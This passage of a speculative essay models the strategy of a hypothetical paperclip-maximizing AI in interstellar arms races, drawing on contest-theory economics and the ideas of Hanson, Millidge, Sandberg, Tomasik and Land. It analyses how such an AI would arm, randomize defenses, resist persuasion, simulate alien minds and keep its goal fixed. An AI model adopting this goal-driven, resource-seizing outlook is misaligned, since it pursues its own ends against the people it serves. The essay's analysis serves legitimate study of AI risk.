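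If one civilization is better at taxing its interior than its neighbor, after a long time it will have far more weapons at their border. The neighbor may see that it would lose and flee or surrender, leaving the attacker with most of its forces to keep advancing. Hanson thinks an attacker moving at 2% of light speed might take the neighbor's whole territory in the roughly 100 billion years before the expansion of space permanently separates galaxy clusters. A young civilization can't rule out such a neighbor, so it may arm heavily before it has met anyone. If both sides do this, most of the effort is wasted.

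Hanson thinks five things together could produce this outcome:

- The civilization as a whole plans for the very long term.
- It can move military resources quickly and cheaply, but can't easily return them to peaceful use.
- Defense has only a small enough advantage over attack.
- Its government is strong enough to tax the interior and ship the proceeds to the border.
- Its government is too weak to stop its own side from fleeing or surrendering when the attacker has overwhelming force.

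A paperclip maximizer clearly meets the first condition and probably meets the fourth. Hanson argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a central government would find it very hard to control distant colonies, partly because the colonies can't wait for its approval. But machines that are all trying to maximize the same total number of paperclips have no reason to evade a tax that increases it, as long as their copies of the goal stay the same.

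But that also makes the fifth condition doubtful. The maximizer's border machines would surrender territory only if this saved paperclips overall, and it could build them to keep fighting even when surrendering territory would save paperclips, so that nobody would expect an easy victory. The nightmare requires a government whose subjects obey when it taxes them but not when it orders them to fight. Human governments have sometimes been like that, but a maximizer seems unlikely to fail in this way.

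### How far an invasion could get

An army moving at 2% of light speed for 100 billion years covers 2 billion light years, if we ignore the expansion of space. The territories in Hanson's model are very roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light years across, so the army could cross all but the largest.

However, ignoring cosmic expansion makes a big difference for an army this slow. Light that leaves today can only reach places that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. An army that always moved at 2% of light speed relative to the galaxies around it would get a fiftieth as far, or about 330 million light years in today's distances. It could take most of the smallest territory but would get only about an eighth of the way across the largest. To cross the largest, it would have to average about 15% of light speed (arithmetic). Hanson's invader therefore threatens the existence of small civilizations,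 while a large one would lose a lot of territory but survive.

The same limit applies to matter sent from the interior to arm the border. At 2% of light speed, matter that starts more than about 330 million light years behind the border could never reach it, so the deep interior of a very large civilization would be no help.

Cargo from behind the frontier would also arrive too late for the first meeting. If the frontier moves at half the speed of light, it reaches the eventual border only 20 million years after settling a galaxy 10 million light years short of it, but cargo from that galaxy takes 500 million years to make the same trip. The two sides would have to begin with whatever their frontier machines had collected on the spot.

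This weakens Hanson's argument that civilizations must commit themselves in ignorance. News travels 50 times as fast as the cargo. If nothing were sent from the galaxy in this example until news arrived from the border, the wait would be 10 million years, adding only 2% to the 500 million years of shipping. Later shipments would also have plenty of time to matter. In *Robin Hanson*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hanson describes a few billion years of expansion followed by about 100 billion years of contact.

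The maximizer has to decide in advance how much matter and energy to leave unused, because it can't send fuel to the border if it has already burned it. So even an unknown rival gives it a reason to delay making some paperclips, but much less reason to build weapons.

### Contest models

Economists have a standard way to estimate how much rivals would spend on arms. In a contest model, each side chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning rises with its own spending and falls with the other side's. The economist Gordon Tullock used such a model for rent-seeking, in which people spend money to capture wealth rather than create it, for example by lobbying for a monopoly. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies the same mathematics to war. If one side spends x and the other spends y, Tullock's formula for the odds is

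p₁/p₂ = (x/y)^m.

The exponent m measures how strongly extra force decides the outcome. A side with twice its rival's force wins two times in three if m is 1, and four times in five if m is 2. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, interpret m as a measure of noise. When m is close to zero, the contest is nearly a lottery, and when m is very large, the bigger force almost always wins.

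Suppose two maximizers each have 1 unit of secure resources and contest a prize worth b. The first one's expected payoff is

1 − x + b·x^m/(x^m + y^m).

It should keep arming until one more unit of arms adds only one unit to its expected winnings. When both sides spend the same amount, the gain from a little more spending works out to mb/(4x) per unit. Setting this equal to 1 gives

x = mb/4.

The formula works only up to m = 2. Beyond that, each side would spend more than half the prize for an even chance of winning it, so it would do better to drop out. But if one side drops out, the other needs hardly any arms, which gives the first a reason to come back. Neither side can settle on a fixed amount of arms.

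If b is 0.04 and m is 1, each side spends 1% of its resources. A layer one galaxy deep around the edge of a territory a billion light years wide contains about 4% of its volume, so b is about 0.04 when neighbors can threaten only each other's outermost galaxies. If b is 1 and m is 2, each side spends 50%. Together they use up as much as the prize is worth, so neither ends up better off than if there had been nothing to fight over.

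Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, put world military spending in 2023 at about 2.3% of total output. National figures rarely fall below 1%, and Saudi Arabia's is around 7%. These are shares of what people produce each year, whereas the maximizer's 1% or 50% is a share of everything it will ever have. Still, 1% is roughly in line with what armed but mostly peaceful neighbors spend on Earth.

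The model applies even if the two sides never fight. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) points out that arms also deter attack and help a side get better terms in a settlement. A peaceful border could therefore still be heavily armed.

### When everything is at stake

In the example, each maximizer's own unit is safe whatever happens. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also consider two sides that fight over everything they produce. Each side then spends a share m/(m + 1) of its resources on arms, which is half when m is 1. Arms are more attractive in this case because a side that makes them gives up output it might have lost to the enemy anyway. *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict* (1997) likewise finds that models of this kind tend to produce higher relative spending than fixed-prize models.

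Arming would take a larger share of a smaller civilization's resources. Suppose one side has 2 units, the other has 1, they are equally good at production, and m is 1. Both then spend 0.75 units on arms, which is 37.5% of the larger side's resources and 75% of the smaller side's. In what Hirshleifer called the paradox of power, the poorer side gains relatively more from fighting and so catches up with the richer one. When m is 1, though, the two sides end up equal only if the poorer side has more than a third of what the richer one has.

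Spending this high might not last. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) argues that rivals with no authority above them can coexist only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and each keeps enough income to survive. If force is very decisive, the arrangement can collapse into disorder or a hierarchy. A maximizer that conquered its only neighbor would no longer need to arm against it, so military spending may end soonest in the cases where it is highest.

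### The chance of a rival and the edge of the defender

The analysis so far assumes that each side knows the other exists. If the maximizer has to arm before it knows whether a rival exists, and thinks the probability is q, it should spend qmb/4. If q is 10%, the earlier figure of 1% falls to 0.1%.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe contests in which one side, usually the defender, wins more often than not when spending is equal. Suppose each unit the defender spends counts for as much as A units of the attacker's, and m is 1. The solution is then that both sides spend

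bA/(1 + A)².

If A is 20 and b is 0.04, that comes to about 0.18% of each side's resources. Under the simpler rule for when conquest is worthwhile, if a captured galaxy is again worth 0.8 of an undamaged one, the defender has to devote 4% of the resources of each galaxy it guards to defense. That is 0.16% of its total resources if it guards only the outer 4% of its territory. The two figures are close because both methods roughly divide the value at stake by the defender's advantage.

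Under Tullock's formula, two maximizers would never leave a border completely unarmed, because if neither had any arms, either could win everything with the smallest force. Hirshleifer considers an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio. This suits wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors, in which the loser keeps something. Both sides may then be content with no arms, or one may submit by spending nothing. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but still keeps about 7% of the prize.

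Some arms would probably be needed even under the difference formula, which might seem a better fit because a galaxy full of scattered, moving habitats has plenty of refuges. For a prize of 0.04, an unarmed peace is stable under that formula only if an attacker that spent 1% of its resources against no opposition could expect to win at most about 73% of the prize (arithmetic). An attacker that can send self-copying probes into unguarded galaxies seems likely to win more than that.

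### Three neighbors

Three territories meet along a line. If the three civilizations are equally strong and two ally against the third, as Hanson suggests, Tullock's formula gives the allies a two-in-three chance of winning if m is 1, or four in five if m is 2. As the allies advanced, they would partly surround the third civilization, which would give them a further advantage.

This possibility could push each of them to arm more heavily, though the risk of punishment by third parties discourages it. In the models that Garfinkel and Skaperdas review, forming groups tends to reduce the overall severity of conflict, even though members may then fight over how to share what they win. Most of a border is also far from any line where three territories meet, so the two-sided estimate probably covers most of the resources that would go to arms.

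### How much of the budget is thought

Arms spending in these models covers everything that helps a side win. Jia and colleagues note that military strength is the product of many inputs. For a maximizer, these would include lasers, fuel, projectiles, sensors and spare factories, as well as the thinking needed to design and direct them. If thinking makes up 10% of arms spending, it uses 0.1% of the maximizer's resources in the mild example and 5% in the severe one. In a territory of a million galaxies, even 0.1% would mean devoting the resources of a thousand galaxies to thinking.

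The 10% figure is invented and may well be too high. The maximizer has to work out a design only once, however many copies it builds, so a larger territory needs more weapons but not necessarily more design work. Weapons also use far more energy than thought. Pushing a billion-kilogram projectile off course takes about 10^20 joules, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for about 160 billion years.

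Much of the budget might also be matter and energy that the maximizer is keeping in reserve. It doesn't care when it gets its paperclips, so by waiting it loses only what decays or leaks away. Suppose it permanently loses only a tenth of its stockpile through fuel use, wear and transport, and can turn the rest into paperclips once the expansion of space has carried its neighbor out of reach. Each unit of arms then permanently uses up a tenth as much, so in the mild example both sides hold ten times as many. The stockpile grows to 10% of their resources, but the permanent loss is still 1%.

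In the severe example, both sides would keep everything they had in reserve and lose a tenth of it instead of half. Hanson's second condition matters so much because his nightmare is as wasteful as losing half only if weapons are hard to convert back, which seems less likely for an owner that wants only matter in a particular shape.

The table compares the main cases when arms can't be converted back. All inputs are illustrative, and the thought column uses the same 10%.

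| What the two sides contest | m | Defender's advantage | Arms | Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize worth 4% of one side's secure resources | 1 | 20 to 1 | 0.18% | 0.018% |
| Prize worth 4% of one side's secure resources | 1 | None | 1% | 0.1% |
| Prize worth 100% of one side's secure resources | 1 | 20 to 1 | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| Prize worth 100% of one side's secure resources | 1 | None | 25% | 2.5% |
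| Prize worth 100% of one side's secure resources | 2 | None | 50% | 5% |
| Everything both sides produce | 1 | None | 50% | 5% |
| Everything both sides produce | 2 | None | 67% | 6.7% |

Doubling m at most doubles the spending. The size of the prize matters more, since spending is 25 times higher when the prize is as large as a whole territory than when it is only the outermost galaxies. The defender's advantage could matter most, because nobody knows it to within several factors of ten. An advantage of 20 to 1 divides spending by about 5.5, while one of a million to one would divide it by 250,000. A strong defense also shrinks the prize by limiting how much territory the neighbor can threaten.

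The share that goes to thought is just as uncertain. If the maximizer needed one galaxy's worth of thinking to design its defenses and used 1% of a million galaxies to build them, thought would make up 0.01% of the resources it put into arms, instead of 10%.

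## Which parts of vigilance need continuing thought

The share of an arms budget that goes to thinking depends on how much of the work machines can do by following stored instructions. Such machines may still compute a great deal. A chess program that examines billions of positions before each move is only applying rules its programmers gave it. The programmers did the open-ended thinking when they designed it. A maximizer could therefore run enormous computers forever after its last new idea.

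### Sensors, lasers and random movement

Most everyday military work seems easy to automate. According to Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the software that steers a relativistic projectile toward a moving target "could even be made today." The defender has a similar task, which is to notice an unusual object, calculate its path, aim a laser and fire. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* describes a defense in which one sensor detects the projectile and an alert spreads at the speed of light to coordinate the response.

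Millidge also wants large installations to change their orbits every few thousand years. That takes an engine, some fuel and a source of random numbers. The defender would keep watch inside its own galaxy by tracking every object above a certain size and examining a random sample of the smaller ones.

Hiding and detecting projectiles is harder to reduce to a routine, because each side tries to outwit the other. An attacker might send decoys, jam sensors, or direct a projectile's waste heat away from the galaxy it is approaching. Millidge therefore thinks the defenses would need extensive testing against projectiles with very sophisticated AI. Designing those tests requires open-ended thought, but the maximizer can do that thinking once and then copy the finished defense system everywhere.

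### An enemy that studies the routine

A defense that stays the same for a billion years gives an intelligent enemy a billion years to find a flaw in it. In Millidge's plan for an attack, the aggressor first spends millions of years mapping the defender's galaxy and checking how predictable its movements are. For example, if the defender's lasers always fire at the nearest object first, the attacker can send decoys ahead of the real projectiles.

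A stored routine can be unpredictable. Suppose a defender has two depots, worth 3 units and 1 unit, and can guard only one at a time. The attacker can strike only one, and a guarded depot survives. If the defender always guards the larger depot, an attacker that notices this will destroy the smaller one, for a loss of 1. If the defender instead picks at random each time, guarding the larger depot with a probability of three quarters, its average loss is 0.75 whichever depot the attacker chooses. Knowing that probability doesn't help the attacker, because it still doesn't know which depot will be guarded next.

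The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each side has a best mixture of this kind in every two-player game with a finite list of moves where one side's gain is the other's loss. Once the maximizer has calculated its mixture, following it requires no insight into the enemy.

The random draws have to stay secret, which is easy if each machine uses a physical process such as radioactive decay. If many machines have to follow the same secret plan, or check that an order is genuine, they need cryptography. A key of 256 binary digits has about 10^77 possible values. At today's background temperature, a computer that used 10^37 watts, roughly the output of a large galaxy, for 100 billion years could erase only about 10^78 bits (calculated from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit). That is about ten erasures per key, and testing a key takes far more. Quantum computers,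 or computers that avoid erasing information, could do better. But each additional digit doubles the number of keys the attacker has to try and adds almost nothing to the defender's work.

Millidge expects cyberwarfare to favor the defender completely in the long run for this reason. But nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are unbreakable, and a mathematical discovery might break one. A one-time pad is provably secure. It is a random key, as long as the message, that the two sides use only once. A maximizer's machines could carry a large stock of these keys when they leave home.

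A simple guard is also hard to persuade. Hanson guesses in *Our Future* that civilizations near the limits of technology would be fairly immune to malicious messages. A routine that ignores everything without a valid key has no opinions for an enemy to change, but a general intelligence that reads and thinks about the enemy's messages might be persuaded by them. A maximizer might therefore prefer to limit open-ended thought near the border.

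Neither method protects against a move that is not on the list. If the attacker invents a weapon that destroys both depots at once, the defender's mixture no longer limits its losses to 0.75. The enemy might also find an error in the routine that testing missed. The maximizer could reduce that risk by using several independent designs, so that one error doesn't disable every guard. Randomization and cryptography make studying the routine much less useful, but they don't rule out either side discovering new ways to fight.

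### Guards for a sleeping owner

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, describe a civilization that guards its territory while doing almost nothing else. They suggest that advanced civilizations might shut down most of their activity for hundreds of billions of years, because computing will take less energy when the universe is colder. Latecomers could take unguarded territory in the meantime, so such a civilization would leave autonomous systems running to stop invaders, young civilizations and any of its own members who tried to resume activity early. These systems might, for example, prevent anyone from launching self-copying probes.

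Individual guards would break down over such a long time, but backup copies help a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that each copy of the guard program has a 1% chance of being lost in any million years, that losses are independent, and that surviving copies replace the lost ones. With ten copies, the chance of losing all of them in the same million years is 10^-20. Over 100 billion years, the chance is about 10^-15. Sandberg and colleagues cite a result that a system can keep some chance of lasting forever if its number of copies grows with the logarithm of time, because the chances of total loss in successive periods then shrink fast enough for their sum to stay below one.

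The independence matters because an enemy that finds a flaw shared by all ten copies can destroy them together, whereas meteors and cosmic rays destroy copies one at a time.

Sandberg and colleagues also consider a border with another civilization of similar strength. A defender might use scorched-earth tactics, destroying whatever it is about to lose so that the invader gains nothing, and the expansion of space would eventually separate the two sides anyway. A stored routine may be particularly good at scorched earth, since the threat works only if the invader believes the defender will carry it out, and a fixed program can't depart from its instructions.

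However, "autonomous" guards may not be simple. Sandberg and colleagues don't specify how intelligent the guards would have to be, and they concede that it is hard to judge whether a civilization could hold its territory. A simple routine could probably recognize the launch of a probe, but judging whether a young civilization is about to invent something dangerous probably takes more thought. A maximizer would mostly avoid having to make that judgment, because no civilization can evolve on a planet it has turned into paperclips.

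The maximizer could also store a general intelligence and leave it switched off. If the guards recorded something that matched nothing in their memory, they would start it up, let it work out a response, and switch it off again. The maximizer would then think only occasionally, perhaps once every billion years. A projectile seen early enough leaves plenty of time for this. A laser gives no warning, so enough guards and stored minds would have to survive the first strike. This arrangement also fails if the guards can't recognize a new weapon as strange.

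### Predicting unknown minds

Strategic vigilance seems to need more open-ended thought, at least at first. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) suggests that a superintelligence might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to find out what sorts of extraterrestrials exist. He raises this because the simulated creatures might suffer. Miller and Turchin later made a similar proposal and added details about how a maximizer would choose its simulations.

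According to *Our Reality*, the maximizer would start by simulating evolved species, because there are far fewer kinds of evolved minds than of possible superintelligences. It would run more simulations of species that appear early in the universe's history, since their AIs would hold the most territory. It might also stop each simulation before the new AI became powerful, because a simulated superintelligence could be dangerous, and real ones like it might regard the simulation as a hostile act.

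The simulations pay off less and less. Suppose the maximizer wants to know how often evolved species produce an AI that would attack a weaker neighbor, so that it can choose the right number of weapons. The error in its estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, N. Near the best number of weapons, a small mistake wastes an amount proportional to the square of the error. The expected waste is therefore about K/N, where K depends on how much is at stake. If each simulation uses an amount c, the maximizer should stop when another one would save less than it uses, at

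N = √(K/c).

For example, if K is 1,000 galaxies and each simulation uses a trillionth of a galaxy, which is a fraction of one star, the best number is about 32 million simulated histories. Together they would use about 0.003% of a galaxy, or several million stars' worth of matter in a galaxy of a few hundred billion stars. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate how a simulation program could be vast by human standards, take up almost none of the maximizer's territory and still come to an end.

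All the simulations would also share the maximizer's own assumptions about biology and history. If one of these is wrong, further simulations will repeat the mistake. To correct it, the maximizer needs observations of real aliens. Hanson points out in *Our Future* that an expanding civilization reaching this part of space in a billion years would probably never have met another expander. The few quiet civilizations it had found would be among its main sources of evidence about what expanders might do, so it should be willing to devote substantial resources to studying us. Remains on the Earth's surface probably wouldn't last a billion years, but objects on the Moon or Mars might.

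The maximizer would finish this research region by region. Once it has found every fossil and abandoned machine in a galaxy, it can learn nothing more from that galaxy. New evidence would come only from its frontier, or from light arriving from far away. Anything it learned at home later on would reach a fast-moving frontier too late to help in the first meeting with a rival. The maximizer would therefore do best to think about unknown rivals near the beginning, and after that only at the frontier.

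Once the maximizer sees a rival, a general survey of possible minds becomes much less useful for dealing with that rival. What the maximizer needs to know about the rival depends partly on whether they are fighting or negotiating. In a pure fight, a good randomized strategy limits the maximizer's losses whatever the rival wants. In a negotiation, the maximizer needs to know what the rival values, because the best available trades depend on that.

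Tomasik expects AIs to plan wars by simulating large numbers of possible battles. He mentions Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program plays out many possible continuations, partly at random, and concentrates on the moves that have gone well so far. Better methods may replace it, but he thinks planning will probably always need some kind of simulation.

Tree search, though, is a stored routine that can choose well among known moves but can't invent new ones. If the simulated soldiers and diplomats are detailed enough to have ideas of their own, open-ended thought might continue inside the simulations while the program running them stays fixed. Tomasik thinks fine-grained simulations could matter morally for a similar reason. A simulation that predicted the outcome equally well but used less computation and didn't simulate minds would suit a maximizer better.

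How long the AI would keep learning about a neighbor depends on how much the neighbor changes. Another maximizer has a fixed goal, so its behavior should become fairly predictable once its weapons stop improving. A society of many minds might change its leaders, alliances and values for as long as it exists, so it would be worth watching closely for much longer. Even then, the AI would need new strategic ideas only when those changes affected the border.

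### Whether science runs out

Some science is unavoidable at the start. Tomasik argues that a generally intelligent paperclip maximizer "will want to do science" and would need scientists and engineers to design its factories and mines. In another essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik expects a rogue AI to make very interesting achievements in science and engineering as it colonizes the galaxy. Neither prediction requires the research to go on forever, because once the maximizer has found the best possible paperclip factory, it can build copies.

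Weapons research is different because a weapon only has to be better than the enemy's defenses, so how much research is enough depends on what the rival might have found. If both sides have reached the technological ceiling, neither can surprise the other.

Hanson estimates that getting close to that ceiling would take a few million years, and Millidge assumes that both of his galaxies are already there. Sandberg and colleagues assume that more than a million years of development should be enough to master the basic laws of nature and their uses. These are guesses, but there are some reasons to believe them.

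Many of the quantities engineers try to improve have limits. Vinding's *The future of growth* quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that computers would reach the theoretical limits of computation within 250 years if their power kept doubling every two years. That would be 125 doublings, or an increase of about 4 × 10^37 times. Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that growth would continue for so long. But even if progress were a thousand times slower, computers would reach the limits in 250,000 years, which is still short compared with the time before two civilizations are likely to meet.

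Weapons have similar limits. A laser beam already travels at the highest speed that known physics allows. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns about 0.7% of its mass into energy, so no fuel can yield more than about 140 times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen fusion. Once a design gets 99% of the way to such a limit, the remaining improvement may not be worth the research.

A maximizer could know every law of physics, including the limits on speed and energy, and still overlook a useful combination of sensors, decoys and projectiles. Similarly, we know all the rules of chess but not the best way to play it. The maximizer would have to search an immense number of possible designs, though most later discoveries would presumably be small improvements.

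The AI could also be wrong about the laws of physics. Sandberg and colleagues accept that even arguments based on well-tested physics may fail because of some unexpected way around them. No experiment can show that nothing remains to be discovered, because an undiscovered effect might appear only at energies nobody has reached, or so rarely that nobody has noticed it.

Undiscovered science could decide a war between superintelligences because they would otherwise be evenly matched. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that two large, mature civilizations would have nearly equal resources available where they meet. If they are also equally good at planning, a weapon known to only one of them might be the main difference left. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and less than seven years later the United States used it to destroy two cities. By this argument, a defender has to discover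 enough science to withstand anything an enemy could build using what the defender hasn't discovered, and it can't know in advance how much is enough.

This is probably the best argument for permanent research, but uncertainty alone doesn't show that the research is worth continuing. Suppose the maximizer starts with a 50% credence that nothing useful is left to find, and that, if something is left, each unit of research has the same unknown chance of finding it, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n units without a discovery, Bayes' rule puts the chance that anything is left at about 1/n, and the chance that the next unit finds something at about 1/n².

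Let one unit be the energy the Sun gives off in a year. Assume, very generously, that a discovery would save a territory of a million galaxies, each with the mass of 100 billion Suns, and that the maximizer can turn all of the territory's matter into energy. The territory is then worth about 1.5 × 10^30 units. Research stops being worthwhile when n² reaches that number, which happens after about 1.2 × 10^15 units. If every star shines like the Sun, a single galaxy produces that much energy in about 12,000 years.

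If the maximizer gives the ceiling a 1% chance at the start, it should keep researching until it has used about 120,000 years of a galaxy's output. If it gives the ceiling no chance at all, it should continue until it has used roughly everything it owns. The amount of research worth doing therefore depends heavily on whether the maximizer takes the possibility of a ceiling seriously, even though it can never be certain of having reached one.

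The calculation also assumes that extremely difficult discoveries are unlikely. If the maximizer suspects that finding the decisive weapon requires an experiment the size of a galaxy, it has reason to devote far more resources to research. Any discovery would also be evidence that more remain to be made, and could restart the research. But if no discovery appears, the maximizer would finish most of the useful science early in its history, after more thought than any human civilization could do.

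### Arms races across millions of light years

Arms races on Earth move quickly because each side soon sees what the other has done. In one exchange, a side acts, the other sees the action and responds, and the first side sees the response. Between galaxies, this takes at least as long as light needs to travel there and back. The table shows how many exchanges fit into 100 billion years if replies are immediate (all figures are calculated). The last column allows for cosmic expansion, which prevents light leaving today from ever reaching places now more than about 16.5 billion light years away.

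| Distance today (light years) | Round trip (years) | Exchanges, ignoring expansion | Exchanges if the galaxies drift apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 5 million | 20,000 | 3,300 |
| 7 million | 14 million | 7,100 | 1,200 |
| 100 million | 200 million | 500 | 80 |
| 1 billion | 2 billion | 50 | 8 |

The expansion of the universe doesn't separate galaxies that gravity holds together, such as the Milky Way and Andromeda, so the figure of 20,000 is the better one for them.

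These numbers count only moves that depend on the result of the previous one. An attacker doesn't have to wait for one projectile to arrive before launching another, and it can test a thousand tricks at once. Even testing in sequence, it could find one flaw among a million possibilities in 20 exchanges if each exchange ruled out half of those left. That would take 100 million years at the distance of Andromeda and 4 billion years at 100 million light years, ignoring cosmic expansion. Distance would therefore not protect a routine that never changed, but it would give the defender a very long time to notice the tests and update the routine.

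An enemy with a base inside the defender's galaxy would learn much faster. If the base were 1,000 light years away, each exchange would take 2,000 years, so 100 billion years would allow 50 million exchanges. The defender should therefore destroy such bases before the enemy learns how the defender's guards behave.

Distance also doesn't slow research at home. Each side could study physics for millions of years between exchanges. The maximizer would learn about its enemy slowly but about nature as fast as before, so it would have to prepare for many possible weapons before seeing which one the enemy chose. If technology has a limit, both sides could reach it before completing a single exchange.

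### How scattering affects thought

A rival might also make the maximizer think less well. A powerful mind works fastest when its parts are close together, because they have to exchange signals. But a large, dense computer is an excellent target. The civilization of scattered habitats that Millidge recommends would be safer, but it would lose some "speed and depth of thinking."

The delays grow with size. A signal crosses a computer as wide as Jupiter in about half a second, so its opposite sides could exchange about 34 trillion messages and replies in a million years. In the same time, two habitats ten light years apart could exchange 50,000, and the opposite edges of a galaxy only five (arithmetic). In an example from Sandberg and colleagues, a message takes 326 million years to cross a civilization the size of a supercluster, a large group of galaxy clusters.

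How much this matters depends on the work. Habitats can run separate simulations or search different sets of weapon designs without consulting each other. But a long argument in which every step depends on the last has to take place inside one habitat if it is ever to finish. Scattering does not necessarily reduce the total amount of thought, but it favors many smaller minds over one very large one.

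Those minds could still be large. Millidge imagines planet-sized computers on unpredictable orbits. The loss would be serious only for thoughts that need an even larger mind, or more energy than a moving habitat can carry.

The maximizer also couldn't safely stay concentrated until it saw a threat, because a laser strike gives no warning. Focusing a beam tightly over millions of light years takes a much wider laser than Millidge assumes, but even a beam as wide as the Earth's orbit could destroy a planet. Large computers would therefore remain vulnerable on any path that an enemy could predict.

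A short period of concentration is much safer, because an attacker's beam from Andromeda, aimed at a new computer in the Milky Way, would arrive five million years after the computer appeared. If the maximizer built the computer somewhere the attacker had no reason to aim at, ran it for 12,000 years and then took it apart, the beam would hit empty space. The maximizer could do some of its deepest thinking this way even with a hostile neighbor, but a rival a few thousand light years away would make this much riskier.

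Thinking also produces heat, which helps an enemy find the thinker. Millidge notes that working industry has to run hot and visible, unlike the spare factories that a defender keeps switched off. Similarly, a computer that runs constantly gives off heat that an attacker can look for, while one that stores a routine and wakes only when a sensor triggers it can stay almost as cold as the space around it. The maximizer would have to keep some sensors active to wake the rest of the system, but these could be small enough that losing many of them would do little harm.

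## Whether competition favors more intelligent agents

A maximizer that stores its routines and switches off its researchers may be choosing well by its own standards and still lose everything to an agent that kept thinking. After enough such losses, agents that think a lot would control most of the universe. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a maximizer would choose to stop thinking, because others would replace the ones that did.

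### Land's argument

The philosopher Nick Land has defended the boldest version of this view in blog posts against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Land starts from the instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, that Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro expect in almost any advanced AI. In "Against Orthogonality", which Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), Land claims that these goals "exhaust the domain of real purposes." He thinks every final value in nature began as a useful means that grew out of proportion. Curiosity, for example, presumably spread because it helped animals find food and avoid danger, but it now leads some people to devote their lives to number theory.

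Pollack finds the claim about nature plausible. But even if it is true, it describes how evolution produces goals, and an engineer might give a machine a goal in some other way.

In another post, "Stupid Monsters", Land doubts that a superintelligent paperclipper is possible. He expects an advanced intelligence to examine its goals as well as its methods, because it works on itself. He points out that evolution failed to make humans care about maximizing the spread of their genes. This seems like weak evidence, because spreading genes was never our goal. Evolution gave us other desires, such as hunger and lust, and we have mostly kept them.

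Land also claims that an AI devoted to improving its own intelligence will defeat any AI tied to an outside goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, develops this claim. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist and that a superintelligence need not be kind, but argues that such a maximizer would tend to lose.

The main reason is what the essay calls the compute penalty of a dumb goal. As a paperclip maximizer learns more physics, it has to keep translating "paperclip", a rough human idea about bent wire, into its new picture of the world. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. A competitor that directly values power and intelligence doesn't have to do either. The essay adds that intelligence helps in every kind of environment, whereas a claw or a shell helps an animal in one.

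Translating its goal into a new understanding of physics probably takes a paperclip maximizer very little effort. It needs to work out what a paperclip is only when that understanding changes, and it can put off making any paperclips until the race is over. An agent that values intelligence also has to decide what counts as intelligence, which is harder to define than a paperclip.

### Wanting intelligence as a means

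The usual reply to Land is that an agent with a fixed goal can value intelligence as a means to that goal. Omohundro (2008) argues that a system will want to improve itself whenever that would help it reach its existing goals. Even if its makers gave it a "revulsion" to changing its own code, it would look for another way to get the same benefit, such as building a second system.

A paperclip maximizer in a dangerous universe would do much the same things as an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake. Both would study physics, collect energy and design better weapons. They would differ mainly in what they did with the matter they no longer needed to compete. Whether a rival can defeat an agent depends only on what the agent does, so competition can favor capable agents without favoring one final goal over another.

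The 2026 essay anticipates this reply, arguing that using intelligence as a means for a while doesn't show that an agent's motives will survive long reflection and repeated changes in its understanding of the world. That may be true, but then the maximizer's problem is that its goal might drift, which could happen without any competitor. If the goal stays fixed, the reply still holds.

Valuing intelligence for its own sake could even be a handicap. Beyond some point, more thinking no longer helps an agent win, but an agent with this value will continue anyway. The extra thinking then contributes no more to winning than making paperclips does. A paperclip maximizer can postpone making paperclips until the war is over, but an agent that wants to be as intelligent as possible at all times can't postpone the extra thinking.

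A commenter on the essay also questioned whether the smartest agents would win, pointing out that ants are very successful. The commenter suggested that small programs that copied themselves quickly and stole each other's best tricks might defeat much cleverer agents by being fast, numerous and varied. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This reply works well for ants but is less convincing for fast replicators that can also borrow designs from their cleverer enemies.

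The essay's author concedes that an AI with a dumb goal might win once and then prevent anyone else from competing, and calls this possibility "the real crux". The author answers that staying in control forever would take a lot of thought, because the winner would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully model. But stored routines could probably do much of that work. And if no rival is left, nobody can replace a winner that stops thinking, so the argument from competition no longer applies.

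### Changing in order to compete

Hanson has a different reason to think that agents with fixed values would fall behind. He expects our descendants to pass through several more ages before they can expand across space and compete with aliens. Each age will probably change people's habits, priorities and styles of thinking, as farming and industry did. People in one age may be horrified by the values of the next and try to prevent that age from coming, and a world government would make this easier. A civilization that stopped such changes might never become a serious competitor.

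This is a problem for human societies because their values and methods tend to change together. According to Hanson, farming brought marriage, war and slavery along with more food. A paperclip maximizer could go through many such ages, replacing every machine and method it has, without changing its goal.

A single-goal AI might still get stuck at its current level of intelligence if it couldn't be sure that a smarter successor would share its goal. A cautious maximizer would then delay the upgrade, while a reckless one would go ahead and might end up with a different goal. If the reckless ones often won, competition would select against keeping a goal fixed. But this pressure lasts only while better designs remain to be found. Hanson's ages also come before a civilization starts to spread, so they help determine who reaches the frontier, but we can infer little from them about how much anyone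 thinks a billion years later.

### What selection needs

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and some way for winners to replace losers. Civilizations may not satisfy all three conditions.

Selection can favor more intelligent agents only if some agents think more than others. Separate civilizations may well differ, but the colonies of a single maximizer are copies that check each other for errors, so selection has little effect inside its territory unless the copies come to differ.

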